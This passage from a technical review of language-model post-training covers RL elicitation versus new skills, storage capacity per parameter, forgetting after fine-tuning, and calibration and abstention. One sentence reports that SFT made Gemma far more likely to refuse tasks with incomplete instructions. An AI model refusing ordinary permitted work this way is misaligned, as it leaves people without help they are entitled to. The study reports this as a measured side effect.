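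To test whether the habits caused the difference, the researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write puzzle solutions that displayed chosen habits, and fine-tuned both models on 1,000 of them before RL. Llama then matched or exceeded Qwen. It did just as well when the examples showed the full set of habits but all ended in wrong answers. Longer answers alone did not help, since Llama stayed at about 30% to 35% when the examples had an empty chain of reasoning or one filled with placeholder tokens to the same length.

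Examples with wrong answers can still help because a failed search through a Countdown puzzle shows how to try a combination, compare the result with the target and move on to another. The examples supplied this way of searching, and RL then selected what worked. When the examples contained all four habits, RL strengthened checking and backtracking and reduced the other two.

The habits can also come from pretraining. Gandhi and colleagues continued Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of maths text that a larger model had selected and rewritten to show the habits. After RL, this version did about as well as Qwen, while a version trained on similar text with few of the habits improved only a little. This is good evidence that the habits matter, at least in Countdown. But they did not measure pass@k, so Llama may already have been able to solve many of the puzzles given enough tries.

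### A few solutions from a teacher

Cai and colleagues had a model answer each training problem 256 times and picked out the problems it solved only after many tries or not at all. A teacher model wrote solutions to 20 to 43 of these problems, and the first model trained on the solutions by SFT before a round of GRPO. They ran this cycle three times with each of five models, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

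The combined method raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points over the starting models on three maths benchmarks, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5 points. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH-500, pass@256 was 73.6% before training, 55.4% after ordinary RL and 88.0% after the combined method. The gains in pass@1 are harder to judge because the paper gives both 63.9% and 46.1% for the same result, Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500.

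These are real gains in what the models could solve within 256 tries, but they don't show that RL found the new solutions. No model was trained on the teacher's solutions alone, or on those solutions followed by ordinary RL on unselected problems. The teacher's solutions could account for much of the gain, even though each model saw only 60 to 103 of them. The teacher was instructed to check its work halfway, consider another method and review its reasoning before answering, which are close to the habits that made the difference for Llama in Countdown.

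A solution may still be within a model's reach even if the model fails to find it in 256 tries. For Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025, ordinary RL alone raised pass@256 from 12.2% to 36.7%, slightly more than the combined method did.

### Combining skills

RL might achieve more without a teacher when a hard task consists of steps the model has already learned. Yuan and colleagues tested this in 2025 with functions that change a string of letters. If one function moves the first letter to the end and another capitalises every letter, nesting them turns "abcd" into "BCDA". *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) credits them with showing that RL can teach a model to nest such functions. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) reused Yuan and colleagues' 24 functions and found that RL after SFT substantially improved accuracy on nested problems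 of different depths.

RL needs some successes to start from. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), RL alone never reached 3% on chains of four functions. Supervised training on combined functions brought accuracy to about 40%, and RL then raised it to about 50% with half as many training tokens. Most of the ability to combine functions therefore came from the supervised examples, and RL extended it.

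Results on Countdown puzzles give some evidence that RL can teach a model to combine skills without examples of the combination. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) represented each solution as a tree of operations. In (a + b) × (c − d), the two halves can be worked out separately, while in a − (b × (c + d)), each step needs the result of the one before. After RL alone, the model could solve puzzles with more numbers than in training and produce solutions with tree shapes absent from RL training. It learned balanced trees, like the first example, before others, and remained unreliable on trees with most of the operations on the right, like the second. However, the shapes absent from RL training may have appeared in the base model's pretraining data.

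Results on harder tasks conflict. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) used RL to train a model to write programs that simulate bouncing objects. On combinations not seen in training, such as a box that both rotates and moves, its programs passed all the tests 60% to 70% of the time, whereas they almost never did before RL. In *OMEGA* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model learned pairs of maths skills separately, often scoring above 69% on each, but the gains did not reliably carry over to problems that needed both.

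*RL Grokking Recipe* attributes the difference to how the skills combine. A programmer can often merge two pieces of simulation code, while a maths problem may need a new idea to connect two methods. The paper's own results support this explanation, since its model's score stayed near zero on motions that needed a new idea, such as perfectly repeating paths.

### Questions that need two searches

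A model with a search tool also has to combine steps. To find the nationality of a film's director, it must first find the director's name and then search for that person. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 200 questions, one by RL with right-or-wrong rewards and the other by SFT on example searches. Half of the questions needed a second search that depended on the first, and half needed two independent searches.

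On 100 new questions of the director kind, the starting model solved 77 within 64 tries, the RL model 81 and the SFT model 73. With a single try, the RL model did slightly worse than the starting model (33.5% vs. 36.3%). This reverses the usual pattern, in which RL helps most with one try.

Zhai and colleagues conclude that RL expanded what the model could do. The RL training used no example searches, so the model found any new solutions itself. But the net gain of four questions comes from five gained and one lost. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 22% of the time. The difference between RL and SFT is more convincing, since the RL model solved nine of the ten questions that only one of the two models solved.

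Zhai and colleagues also found that RL mainly made some of the starting model's existing strategies more common. Over 64 tries per question, the starting model used an average of 40 different search sequences, the RL model 46 and the SFT model 15. These results fit elicitation better than a new capability, and suggest that SFT did worse because it left the model with too few approaches.

### Gains from random rewards

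RL can raise scores even when the rewards contain no information about which answers are right. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with randomly assigned rewards, and its score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. So at most 7.7 points of the larger gain seem to need correct rewards. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards.

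*Spurious Rewards* attributes the effect of random rewards to GRPO favouring what the model already tends to write. GRPO limits how far an update can change a token's probability, for example to 20% above or below its previous value. Random rewards push a token's probability up about as often as down, but for a token at 90% the upper limit would be 108%, so the limit restricts only decreases. Tokens that are already likely therefore tend to become more likely. In Qwen, this strengthened a habit of reasoning in code that often led to right answers.

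Another explanation is that Qwen had memorised the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. The gains from random rewards also largely vanished on AIME 2025, a newer test. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) replies that its own RL training data do not appear among Qwen's listed sources, but Qwen could still have seen the test problems.

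Format probably contributed too. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that the chat template substantially lowered the Qwen base models' scores, so training could easily raise them by recovering that loss. The version of Qwen2.5-Math that Alibaba had already post-trained gained very little.

Clay and colleagues also suggest that the effect of random rewards depends on the range of training prompts. A random reward reinforces whatever the model writes. If every prompt is a maths problem and the model's most likely answers are right, training makes right answers more common. If the prompts cover many subjects, the rewards reinforce all kinds of text and the output becomes more random. Qwen2.5-Math-7B did improve when trained with random rewards on 100 maths prompts, while training on 10,000 prompts from ordinary chats hardly changed its MATH score and lowered its score on AMC problems.

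Their results with OLMo 3 fit less well. Random rewards on 10,000 mixed prompts ruined the fine-tuned model's scores in arithmetic, general knowledge and instruction following. With 100 maths prompts, the damage was mostly confined to maths. The model's GSM8K score fell from 86% to about 32%, while the other two scores fell by only two or three points. If random rewards simply reinforced the model's usual answers, a model that already solved 86% of the problems should have improved. The narrow set also repeated each prompt far more often, so the comparison can't separate the effects of range and repetition.

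*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) isolates the effect of the prompt better. It trained an OLMo 2 model with random rewards on meaningless strings of tokens, either alone or after an instruction to solve a maths problem. The two prompts led to sharply different results, although neither the strings nor the rewards contained any mathematics. Evidently, an instruction that brings out maths behaviour the model already has can be enough to change what random rewards reinforce.

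## Adding facts to a model with limited storage

A fact from after pretraining ended, such as who won a later election, has to come from new text because outcome RL can't supply it. For a small model, it matters how much each parameter can store and how adding facts through fine-tuning affects existing knowledge.

### Counting the bits in a model

Nobody knows exactly how much information ordinary web text contains, so researchers measure storage with invented data. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) made up as many as 20 million people for *Physics of Language Models*. A program picked each person's gender, birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer at random from fixed lists and wrote a short biography. The list of birth cities had 200 entries, so each person's city carries log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits. All the attributes together carry 47.6 bits per person.

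They trained models with 1 million to 500 million parameters from scratch on the biographies and checked how much probability each model gave to the right values. A model that is certain of the right city has stored all 7.6 bits. If it gives the right city a probability of 1/4, it still lacks 2 bits and has stored 5.6, and at 1/200 it has stored nothing. The number of bits per parameter is

R = N · [(log₂ N₀ − L_name) + (47.6 − L_value)] / P

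where N is the number of people, N₀ the number of possible names (160 million) and P the number of parameters. L_name and L_value are the average numbers of bits the model still lacks for a name and for a person's attributes. How well it predicts the rest of each sentence doesn't count.

When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the models stored up to about 2 bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. Depth and width made little difference. When each fact appeared only 100 times, the models stored at most about 1 bit per parameter.

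*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured storage by training models on random strings. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, which makes 11 bits per token and 704 bits per string. Random strings contain no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorising them. In models with between 100,000 and 20 million parameters, the amount memorised grew with the dataset and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.86 million parameters memorised at most about 25 million bits, equivalent to 36,000 complete strings.

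### Why the two figures differ

Allen-Zhu and Li count only the facts, but their models also had to learn the sentences that contained them. Morris and colleagues count everything a model memorises about its text. This difference probably explains part of the gap between their capacity estimates, though perhaps not much of it. When Allen-Zhu and Li gave each person one fixed biography, so that the model could use parameters to memorise its wording, capacity fell only slightly.

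The amount of repetition differed too. Morris and colleagues trained each model on about 2 billion strings, counting repeats, so each string in a dataset of 36,000 would appear more than 50,000 times. In a dataset of 8 million, each string appeared only about 256 times, and the model they examined stored about 55% of its maximum.

*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied Morris and colleagues' approach to random labels and found a much lower figure, 0.78 bits per parameter. Any such figure therefore depends on the data and training as well as the model.

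Storing each parameter at higher precision adds little capacity. Morris and colleagues found that going from 16 to 32 bits raised capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li found that compressing a trained model to 8 bits per parameter reduced its capacity by almost nothing, but compressing it to 4 bits cut capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter. The loss at 4 bits matters particularly for small models, because people often compress them that far to run them on a phone or laptop.

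### What a 973-million-parameter model could hold

For a model the size of Minder's, the two main figures give

973 million × 2 = 1.95 billion bits, or about 240 megabytes

973 million × 3.6 = 3.50 billion bits, or about 440 megabytes

The parameters themselves take up about 1,950 megabytes at 16 bits each.

At 47.6 bits per person, 240 megabytes is enough for about 40 million of the invented biographies, but the model would have to be trained on each one about 1,000 times. At roughly 70 tokens per biography, that is 2.8 trillion tokens, nearly 400 times the 7.35 billion used to pretrain Minder. Well-known facts recur often in web text, but most facts can't have appeared close to 1,000 times in Minder's pretraining data. Too little repetition would have limited how many facts the model learned, regardless of its storage capacity.

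Junk text in the training data can also reduce how many useful facts a model stores. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed one part useful text with seven parts junk. The model's capacity for useful facts fell by 95% when each fact appeared 100 times, but by only about 25% when each appeared 1,000 times. When they put a special token in front of the useful text, much as a web page might start with "wikipedia.org", the loss at 100 appearances shrank to 50%.

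The number of real facts that fit in a megabyte also varies. Some take fewer bits to store than random facts because they are partly predictable from others. For example, someone born in Lisbon probably speaks Portuguese. But facts have to share the model's parameters with grammar, arithmetic and everything else the model can do.

Estimates for real knowledge therefore vary widely. Allen-Zhu and Li calculate that a 7-billion-parameter model could hold more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate that a model would need about 1,000 billion parameters to memorise Wikidata, a database of facts, in 100 passes. Wikidata covers many more people, places and things than Wikipedia does, so the two estimates don't directly contradict each other, but neither is a safe basis for predicting what a small model will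 know.

### Known and unknown facts in fine-tuning

A developer can try to add facts after pretraining by fine-tuning the model on questions and answers. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) ran the founding experiment on the effects of doing this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They used Google's PaLM 2-S, the middle of five sizes, and don't give its parameter count.

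First they had to find out which facts the base model knew. They put each question to it in ten prompts, each with four solved examples, and collected the most probable answer and 16 sampled ones every time. That made 170 answers per question, which they used to sort the facts:

- **Highly known:** the most probable answer was right with all ten prompts.
- **Maybe known:** it was right with some of them.
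- **Weakly known:** it was never right, but at least one sampled answer was.
- **Unknown:** all 170 answers were wrong.

About 36% of the facts were unknown to the model. For example, when asked where a place called Benedict is, it suggested Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas, but never Hubbard County.

They then fine-tuned the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts and tested it on other questions. Accuracy on those questions usually peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the training data, when the model had learned most of the known answers but only a small fraction of the unknown ones. By 50 passes it had learned all the answers, and its test accuracy had fallen. The table shows the results of training on one kind of fact at a time.

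| Training facts | All test facts, stopped early | All test facts, 50 passes | Highly known test facts, stopped early | Highly known test facts, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Maybe known | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Weakly known | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

After 50 passes through unknown facts, the model got nearly half of the highly known test questions wrong. Across all the mixtures, a simple formula fitted the test accuracy well (R² = 0.86):

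accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 · K − 8.3 · U

K and U are the known and unknown examples the model had learned, as fractions of the training set. Learning unknown examples that make up a tenth of the training set lowers the model's accuracy by about 0.8 points. Accuracy also fell on kinds of question that were absent from training. For example, learning where unfamiliar places are could make the model worse at saying who founded a company.

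Gekhman and colleagues think the model learns to give answers unsupported by anything it knows. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites evidence for another mechanism, in which the answer to a newly learned fact becomes more probable even in unrelated contexts. Under either explanation, the model could still hold the old facts. Accuracy on a single answer can't show whether it does, but running the same 170 prompts and samples on the fine-tuned model would help.

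The experiment covered only one model, and the strength of the effect at 4 billion parameters or fewer is still unclear. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites a finding that 7-billion-parameter models acquire facts considerably more effectively than 1-billion-parameter ones, which suggests that new facts are at least no easier for small models to learn.

If small models learn unknown facts as slowly as PaLM 2-S, Minder's MMLU practice questions probably taught his model few new facts, because it saw each question only three times. That would support his view that the model mostly learned the format. This argument is indirect because his training settings were different and his questions came with answer options.

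### New facts that a model can use

Repeating a fact in the form it was taught doesn't prove much, so Raghavendra and colleagues tested whether a model could combine new facts with old ones. They collected 100 news events from after the pretraining cutoff of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and wrote two questions about each. One event was that Miley Cyrus had the most-streamed song of 2023 on Spotify. The direct question was which artist had that song, and the two-step question was who that artist's father is. The model had probably learned who her father is during pretraining, but not the news about the song.

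They fine-tuned two versions of the model on the direct questions, with answers that first recalled the event. One was the base model, and the other had already practised answering step by step on 2,700 questions that added no recent facts. They also tried putting the event in the prompt instead of fine-tuning. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly.

| Model and question | No new facts | Fine-tuned on the events | Event in the prompt |
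|---|---|---|---|
| Base, direct | 8% | 65% | 49% |
| Base, two-step | 12% | 37% | 34% |
| Practised, direct | 32% | 81% | 86% |
| Practised, two-step | 27% | 55% | 71% |

The scores on the direct questions after fine-tuning largely reflect memorisation, since the models had trained on those same questions. The two-step questions were new, and both models improved on them by at least 25 points. Post-training therefore added knowledge that the models could use to answer new questions, which is evidence against the strict claim that all of a model's knowledge comes from pretraining.

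Raghavendra and colleagues also conclude that practice in reasoning helps a model absorb new facts, but the evidence for this is weaker. Fine-tuning on the events raised the two-step score by 25 points in the base model and 28 in the practised one, and with 100 questions a 3-point difference could easily be due to chance. The practised model was already 15 points ahead before this fine-tuning. Practice made a much clearer difference when the event was in the prompt. Including it raised the score by 22 points in the base model and 44 in the practised one.

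The form of the training text also mattered. When they trained the base model on the event statements alone, for three passes, its two-step score reached only 16%. Allen-Zhu and Li's results with biographies suggest that plain text works better when its wording varies. A model that sees one fixed biography 1,000 times can learn to recite it but, according to earlier work they cite, can then answer almost no questions about the person. If the wording and order change each time, the model can answer questions about the facts after fine-tuning, and its capacity is the same or slightly higher. Forty rewrites by another language model, each seen 25 times, gave nearly the same capacity.

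Those models learned the biographies while being pretrained from scratch, so the method may work less well in post-training. But testing it on a small set of facts would take little compute. Showing a model 1,000 versions of each of the 100 news events, at 50 tokens per version, would take 5 million tokens, about a hundredth of Minder's SFT data.

### What fine-tuning takes away

Broad studies of forgetting measure much more than facts. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) gave seven post-trained models, two of them with 4 billion parameters, further training on legal or medical data mixed with general examples, then measured how far each model's results on 28 benchmarks had moved from where they started. When the amount and subject mix of the data were matched, SFT caused an average loss of 12.7%, compared with about 2.5% for DPO, a common method of preference training.

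The averages include changes that few people would call forgetting, such as shorter answers and fewer bullet points. After SFT on legal data, combined scores for knowledge, maths and code fell by 4.3% in the Llama models and 11.3% in the Gemma models, but held steady in the Qwen models. The declines were mainly in maths and code. The Llama models also lost up to 29.4% on tests in other languages, and Gemma became far more likely to refuse a task with incomplete instructions. Model size had no consistent effect, although the losses in maths were largest in the small and medium-sized models.

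Some of these losses were easy to reverse. SFT reduced the Llama models' ability to follow instructions by 13.5%, but a round of DPO cut the loss to 1.7%. The models may have relearned the skill from the preference data, but such a quick recovery suggests that much of it remained after SFT.

Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, compared nearly 30 models with their earlier versions question by question, because an average can hide large changes. Suppose a model gets 60% of four-option questions right both before and after training. The average hasn't moved, but 15% of the questions may have gone from right to wrong and another 15% from wrong to right. Some of the first group will have been lucky guesses. With accuracy a before training, b after it and k options, they estimate the share lost by chance as

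(1 − a) / (k − 1) · (1 − b)

In this example it is 0.4 / 3 × 0.4, or 5.3%, which leaves 9.7% as forgetting.

By this measure, ordinary instruction tuning usually made models forget the answers to less than 20% of the questions. Losses were largest in culture and general knowledge, and gains were largest in maths. Reasoning training of base models brought similar losses and larger gains in maths and logic. This fits the difference between procedures and facts, since practising some maths problems can help a model solve others, but remembering one president doesn't help it remember another.

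Harmon and colleagues found that larger models generally forgot less, but Thede and colleagues did not. Harmon and colleagues compared models that developers had already released, whose training may have differed with size. Thede and colleagues trained all their models in the same way but had only seven. It is therefore uncertain whether small models forget more.

Harmon and colleagues also warn that an answer counted as forgotten may only have become harder to elicit. Some models trained on code put their answers inside Python programs, and others gave a number when the test required the letter of an option. A model can lose points for things it still knows because of these habits, as with the boxed letters that Lyu studied.

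### Forgetting and full storage

Training on new facts must have made Gekhman and colleagues' model forget by disturbing how it retrieved or chose its answers, because the new facts needed too little storage to displace so many old ones. The training set had about 6,000 examples. At 20 bits per fact, that is 15 kilobytes, less than a ten-thousandth of what a one-billion-parameter model can hold at 2 bits per parameter. Even if the model had been full and each new fact had pushed out an old one, it would have lost only a tiny share of its knowledge. Instead, it lost nearly half of its right answers to highly known questions. RL caused a similar disturbance when it made a nanochat model stop before giving its letter count.

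A model with full storage also doesn't necessarily show signs of forgetting, and it can even get better at most tests. When Morris and colleagues trained models on more random strings than the models could hold, the total amount they memorised stopped growing. With ordinary text, the models began to keep fewer details of individual passages and rely more on general patterns, which improved their predictions on new text.

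Minder's model was probably in this position before post-training began. At 3 bits per token, its pretraining text contained about 22 billion bits, more than six times the model's capacity at 3.6 bits per parameter. Yet RL on GSM8K lowered its scores on the multiple-choice tests by at most a few points.

An experiment could test whether interference or storage limits how many facts a small model can learn. It would teach the model invented facts in batches, with plenty of repetition and with earlier batches mixed back in. If interference is the limit, this review should protect the old facts, and the total number of bits recovered should keep rising. If storage is the limit, the total should level off despite the review.

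## Confident wrong answers

A small model can store only a fraction of the facts people might ask about, yet it answers nearly every question. Gekhman and colleagues found that fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts made their model less accurate, but ordinary SFT is enough to produce confident errors, because its examples nearly always contain an answer. All 299,526 multiple-choice examples in Minder's data end in a letter, whether or not his model had the information to pick the right one.

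Suppose a model has learned from many examples to answer a question about a singer's birthplace with "She was born in", then a town and a full stop. For a famous singer, pretraining has made one town far more probable than the rest. For an obscure one, the model may spread its probability over hundreds of towns and give the most likely one only 4%. It still has to produce a next token, and the finished sentence reads as smoothly as the one about the famous singer.

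### Three ways to express doubt

The 4% is a token probability, which the reader never sees. A model can also express its confidence in words, such as "I'm 90% sure", or decline to answer. It generates a stated confidence like any other text, so the figure may not match the token probability.

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of 100 answers it gives at 80% confidence, 80 should be right. The usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts answers into groups by confidence and averages the gaps:

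ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total. If a model gives 100 answers at 80% confidence and 100 at 60%, and gets 60 right in each group, the gaps are 0.20 and 0, so the ECE is 0.10. The ECE doesn't show whether a model is too confident or not confident enough. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) therefore also uses calibration bias, which is accuracy minus average confidence. In this example it is −0.10, and a negative value means the model is overconfident.

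A model can be perfectly calibrated even when its confidence can't separate right answers from wrong ones. This happens, for example, if it gives each of four options 25% every time. AUROC measures this separation as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

### Why a model guesses

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the 600-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. The researchers trace such errors first to pretraining and then to the way developers score models.

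Nothing about a person's name predicts a birthday, so a model can only memorise it. Kalai and colleagues relate the errors a model generates to a yes-or-no test on a mixture of half true and half false statements. The test counts a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a set threshold. They prove that

err ≥ 2 · err_test − |V| / |E| − δ

where err is the share of the model's output that is false, err_test is its error rate on the test, |V| and |E| are the numbers of possible valid and false statements, and δ measures miscalibration. For birthdays there are 364 wrong dates for each right one, so |V| / |E| is about 0.003. If a well-calibrated model misjudges 10% of the test, at least 20% or so of the birthdays it generates must be wrong.

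For facts without a pattern, they expect the error rate to be at least the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. An earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), finds no statistical reason for pretraining to cause errors on facts that appear more than once, or on arithmetic. Small models make both kinds of error; Minder's model, for example, produced "23 plus 58 equals 58". These errors must therefore have other causes, such as limited storage or a poorly learned arithmetic procedure.

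The second half of the argument is about tests that give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". Suppose two models each know 40 of 100 answers and have a 10% chance of guessing each of the other 60. The model that declines when unsure scores 40, and the one that guesses scores 46 on average. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists MMLU-Pro, GPQA, MATH and several other widely used benchmarks that score this way.

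A penalty λ for wrong answers changes the result. With a chance p of being right, the expected score of a guess is

p − λ · (1 − p)

This is above zero, the score for declining, only if p is greater than λ / (1 + λ). With λ = 1, a guess at p = 0.1 is worth 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, so the guessing model's total falls to 46 − 54 = −8 while the other's stays at 40. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) suggests λ = 1 for homework help and λ = 100 for medical diagnosis, which means answering only above 50% confidence for homework and 99% for diagnosis.

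This explanation fits outcome RL best, where a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn the same reward. It is less convincing for SFT, where the model copies example answers and gets no reward for its own guesses. Test scores could still have an indirect effect if developers use them to choose training data.

A penalty for wrong answers also doesn't by itself show which model is more useful. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) rescored eight large models from 2024 on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. With λ = 1, Claude 3 Haiku, which got 5.1% right and declined 75.3%, overtook GPT-4o, which got 38.2% right and 60.8% wrong. A model that declined every question would have scored higher than either.

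### Calibration before and after post-training

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared base and post-trained versions of six models on MMLU, taking the probabilities of the four letters as confidence. Two of the models have 4 billion parameters:

| Version and prompt | Qwen3 4B, accuracy | Qwen3 4B, ECE | Gemma 3 4B, accuracy | Gemma 3 4B, ECE |
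|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, plain prompt | 67.7% | 0.04 | 49.5% | 0.06 |
| Post-trained, plain prompt | 69.8% | 0.24 | 57.0% | 0.38 |
| Post-trained, chat template | 73.0% | 0.24 | 58.1% | 0.42 |

Post-training made both models more accurate but much worse calibrated, and the chat template explains little of the worse calibration. A model that gave one answer 100% probability on every question and was right 58% of the time would have an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.42, so Gemma evidently put nearly all its probability on one letter for almost every question. In each of the three model families, ECE rose at least about twice as much in the smaller model as in the larger one.

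Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, explain this by what each kind of training optimises. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and from everything the model has learned, A is right in 70% of such cases. Next-token prediction has the lowest loss when the model gives A 70%. In outcome RL, a model that chooses A with probability q earns an average of

0.7q + 0.3(1 − q)

which is highest when q = 1. RL therefore pushes the model towards certainty although the evidence for A is no better than before.

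They tested this by further training Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which had already been through RL, with each method on the same seven tasks. For tasks with open answers, they asked the model whether its own answer was correct and used the probability of "Yes" as its confidence.

| Further training | Accuracy, seven tasks | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 | 54.2% |
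| SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 | 52.5% |
| RL (GRPO) | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 | 54.4% |
| Preference training (DPO) | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 | 53.3% |

Xie and colleagues' experiment shows that SFT can repair calibration. On TriviaQA, which asks short factual questions, SFT cut the expected calibration error from 0.255 to 0.050 without making the model more accurate. The model gained no facts overall, but its confidence became a much better guide to which answers were right. Xie and colleagues also claim that RL and DPO made confidence less reliable, but their figures give little support for this, because calibration error fell with both methods and only DPO lowered the AUROC.

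SFT doesn't always improve calibration. Xie and colleagues' training data included examples of judging whether an answer was correct, so the model was trained on exactly what they measured. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) also found that SFT on the task improved calibration, while GRPO hardly did. But *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found that general instruction tuning can make calibration worse. SFT teaches a model to match the frequencies in its examples. If the examples are all confident answers to other kinds of question, those frequencies are a poor guide to how often the model will be right.

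The repair makes the model's confidence useful for deciding when to look up documents. In another test, Xie and colleagues let the model do this whenever its confidence fell below a threshold. The starting model looked something up for 25% to 31% of questions whether the threshold was 0.1 or 0.9, because its confidence was nearly always close to 0 or 1. After SFT, the share ranged from 1.6% to 83.5% depending on the threshold.

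### Training a model to say it doesn't know

The simplest way to teach refusal is to include it in the SFT examples, but the choice of questions matters. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) sets up two versions with medical questions. In one, "I don't know" replaces a random 30% of the answers, and in the other it replaces the answers to questions the base model got wrong. Suppose a model can answer half of 100 test questions. If it learned only to decline 30% of questions at random, it would withhold about 15 right answers and avoid about 15 wrong ones. If it learned to decline only the questions it would get wrong, it would avoid 50 errors without withholding any right answers. Real training should produce a result somewhere between these two, partly because a model can miss a question it usually gets right and then be trained to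 decline it.

RL can teach refusal with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. If six of eight samples are wrong and two decline, the average reward is −0.75, so before GRPO divides by the spread, declining gets an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong answer gets −0.25. *TruthRL* (2025) found that refusals became steadily more common on questions where every sample was either wrong or a refusal. *KARL* (2026) describes how this can go too far. Once every sample declines, the model stops learning from that question, just as it does when every sample is wrong, even if practice would have taught it the answer. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) raises this as an objection to the penalties that Kalai and colleagues recommend. *TIAR* (2026) instead criticises this reward for fixing the confidence threshold for answering at 50%,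 however hard the questions are.

In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) found no consistent gain from reinforcement learning on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3. Leaving the model unchanged and training a separate adapter to judge its answers worked better. On TriviaQA, the adapter raised the share of questions answered from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut the error rate among those answers from 23.0% to 14.5%, compared with a filter based on the model's own calibrated confidence.

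That still means about 26 right answers, 5 wrong ones and 69 refusals per 100 questions. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 got 54% of TriviaQA right when it answered every question, so the larger model probably withheld many right answers, though the two studies may have graded differently. The thresholds were strict, at 65% and 85%, and the model would withhold fewer answers with a lower one.

### A signal that the answer doesn't follow

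Refusal training can only be selective if the model has an internal signal that separates questions it can answer from those it can't. Small models have such a signal. On TriviaQA, Xie and colleagues' starting model gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one 83% of the time. Gemma 3 4B did so 78% of the time, although its calibration error was 0.41.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the signal in ten post-trained models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, half of them with 3 or 4 billion. Just before each reply, they compared the scores of the most likely token that begins an answer and the most likely token that begins a refusal. For one unanswerable question, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 scored the answer token 3.25 higher, which made it about 26 times as probable as the refusal token.

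On average, this difference separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.81. But the models favoured answering 27% of the unanswerable ones, and Gemma 3 4B favoured answering 41%. Components in the earlier layers increased the tendency to answer, and later ones counteracted it too weakly. A small classifier that used these components as input made the right choice 12.2 percentage points more often than the models did and wrongly declined to answer 2.5 times less often.

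That is good evidence of unused information, but it doesn't quite address missing facts. The questions either had no definite answer or came with a text that didn't contain the answer. A model may recognise such questions without being able to tell which facts, such as a particular person's birthday, it never learned. The TriviaQA results are more direct evidence about that second ability.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that part of overconfidence is purely behavioural. They asked models how likely an answer was to be correct, presenting the same answer either as the assistant's own or as the user's. Gemma 3 4B's confidence was 31 points higher when the answer was presented as its own, and Qwen3 4B's was 16 points higher. Moving the answer to the user's turn reduced overconfidence without any training or added knowledge.

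Models with similar knowledge can also differ in how often they decline to answer. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 each described 38.8% of the test's subjects correctly. Llama declined far more often, so it made up answers for 30.0% of the subjects, compared with 58.7% for Gemma.

### How post-training changes the read-out

In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) tested whether post-training changes the information inside a model or how its answers use that information. The study covers six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and their post-trained versions, but only Gemma 3 4B counts as small. The tasks included judging whether a German text came from a person or an AI, and judging negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China."

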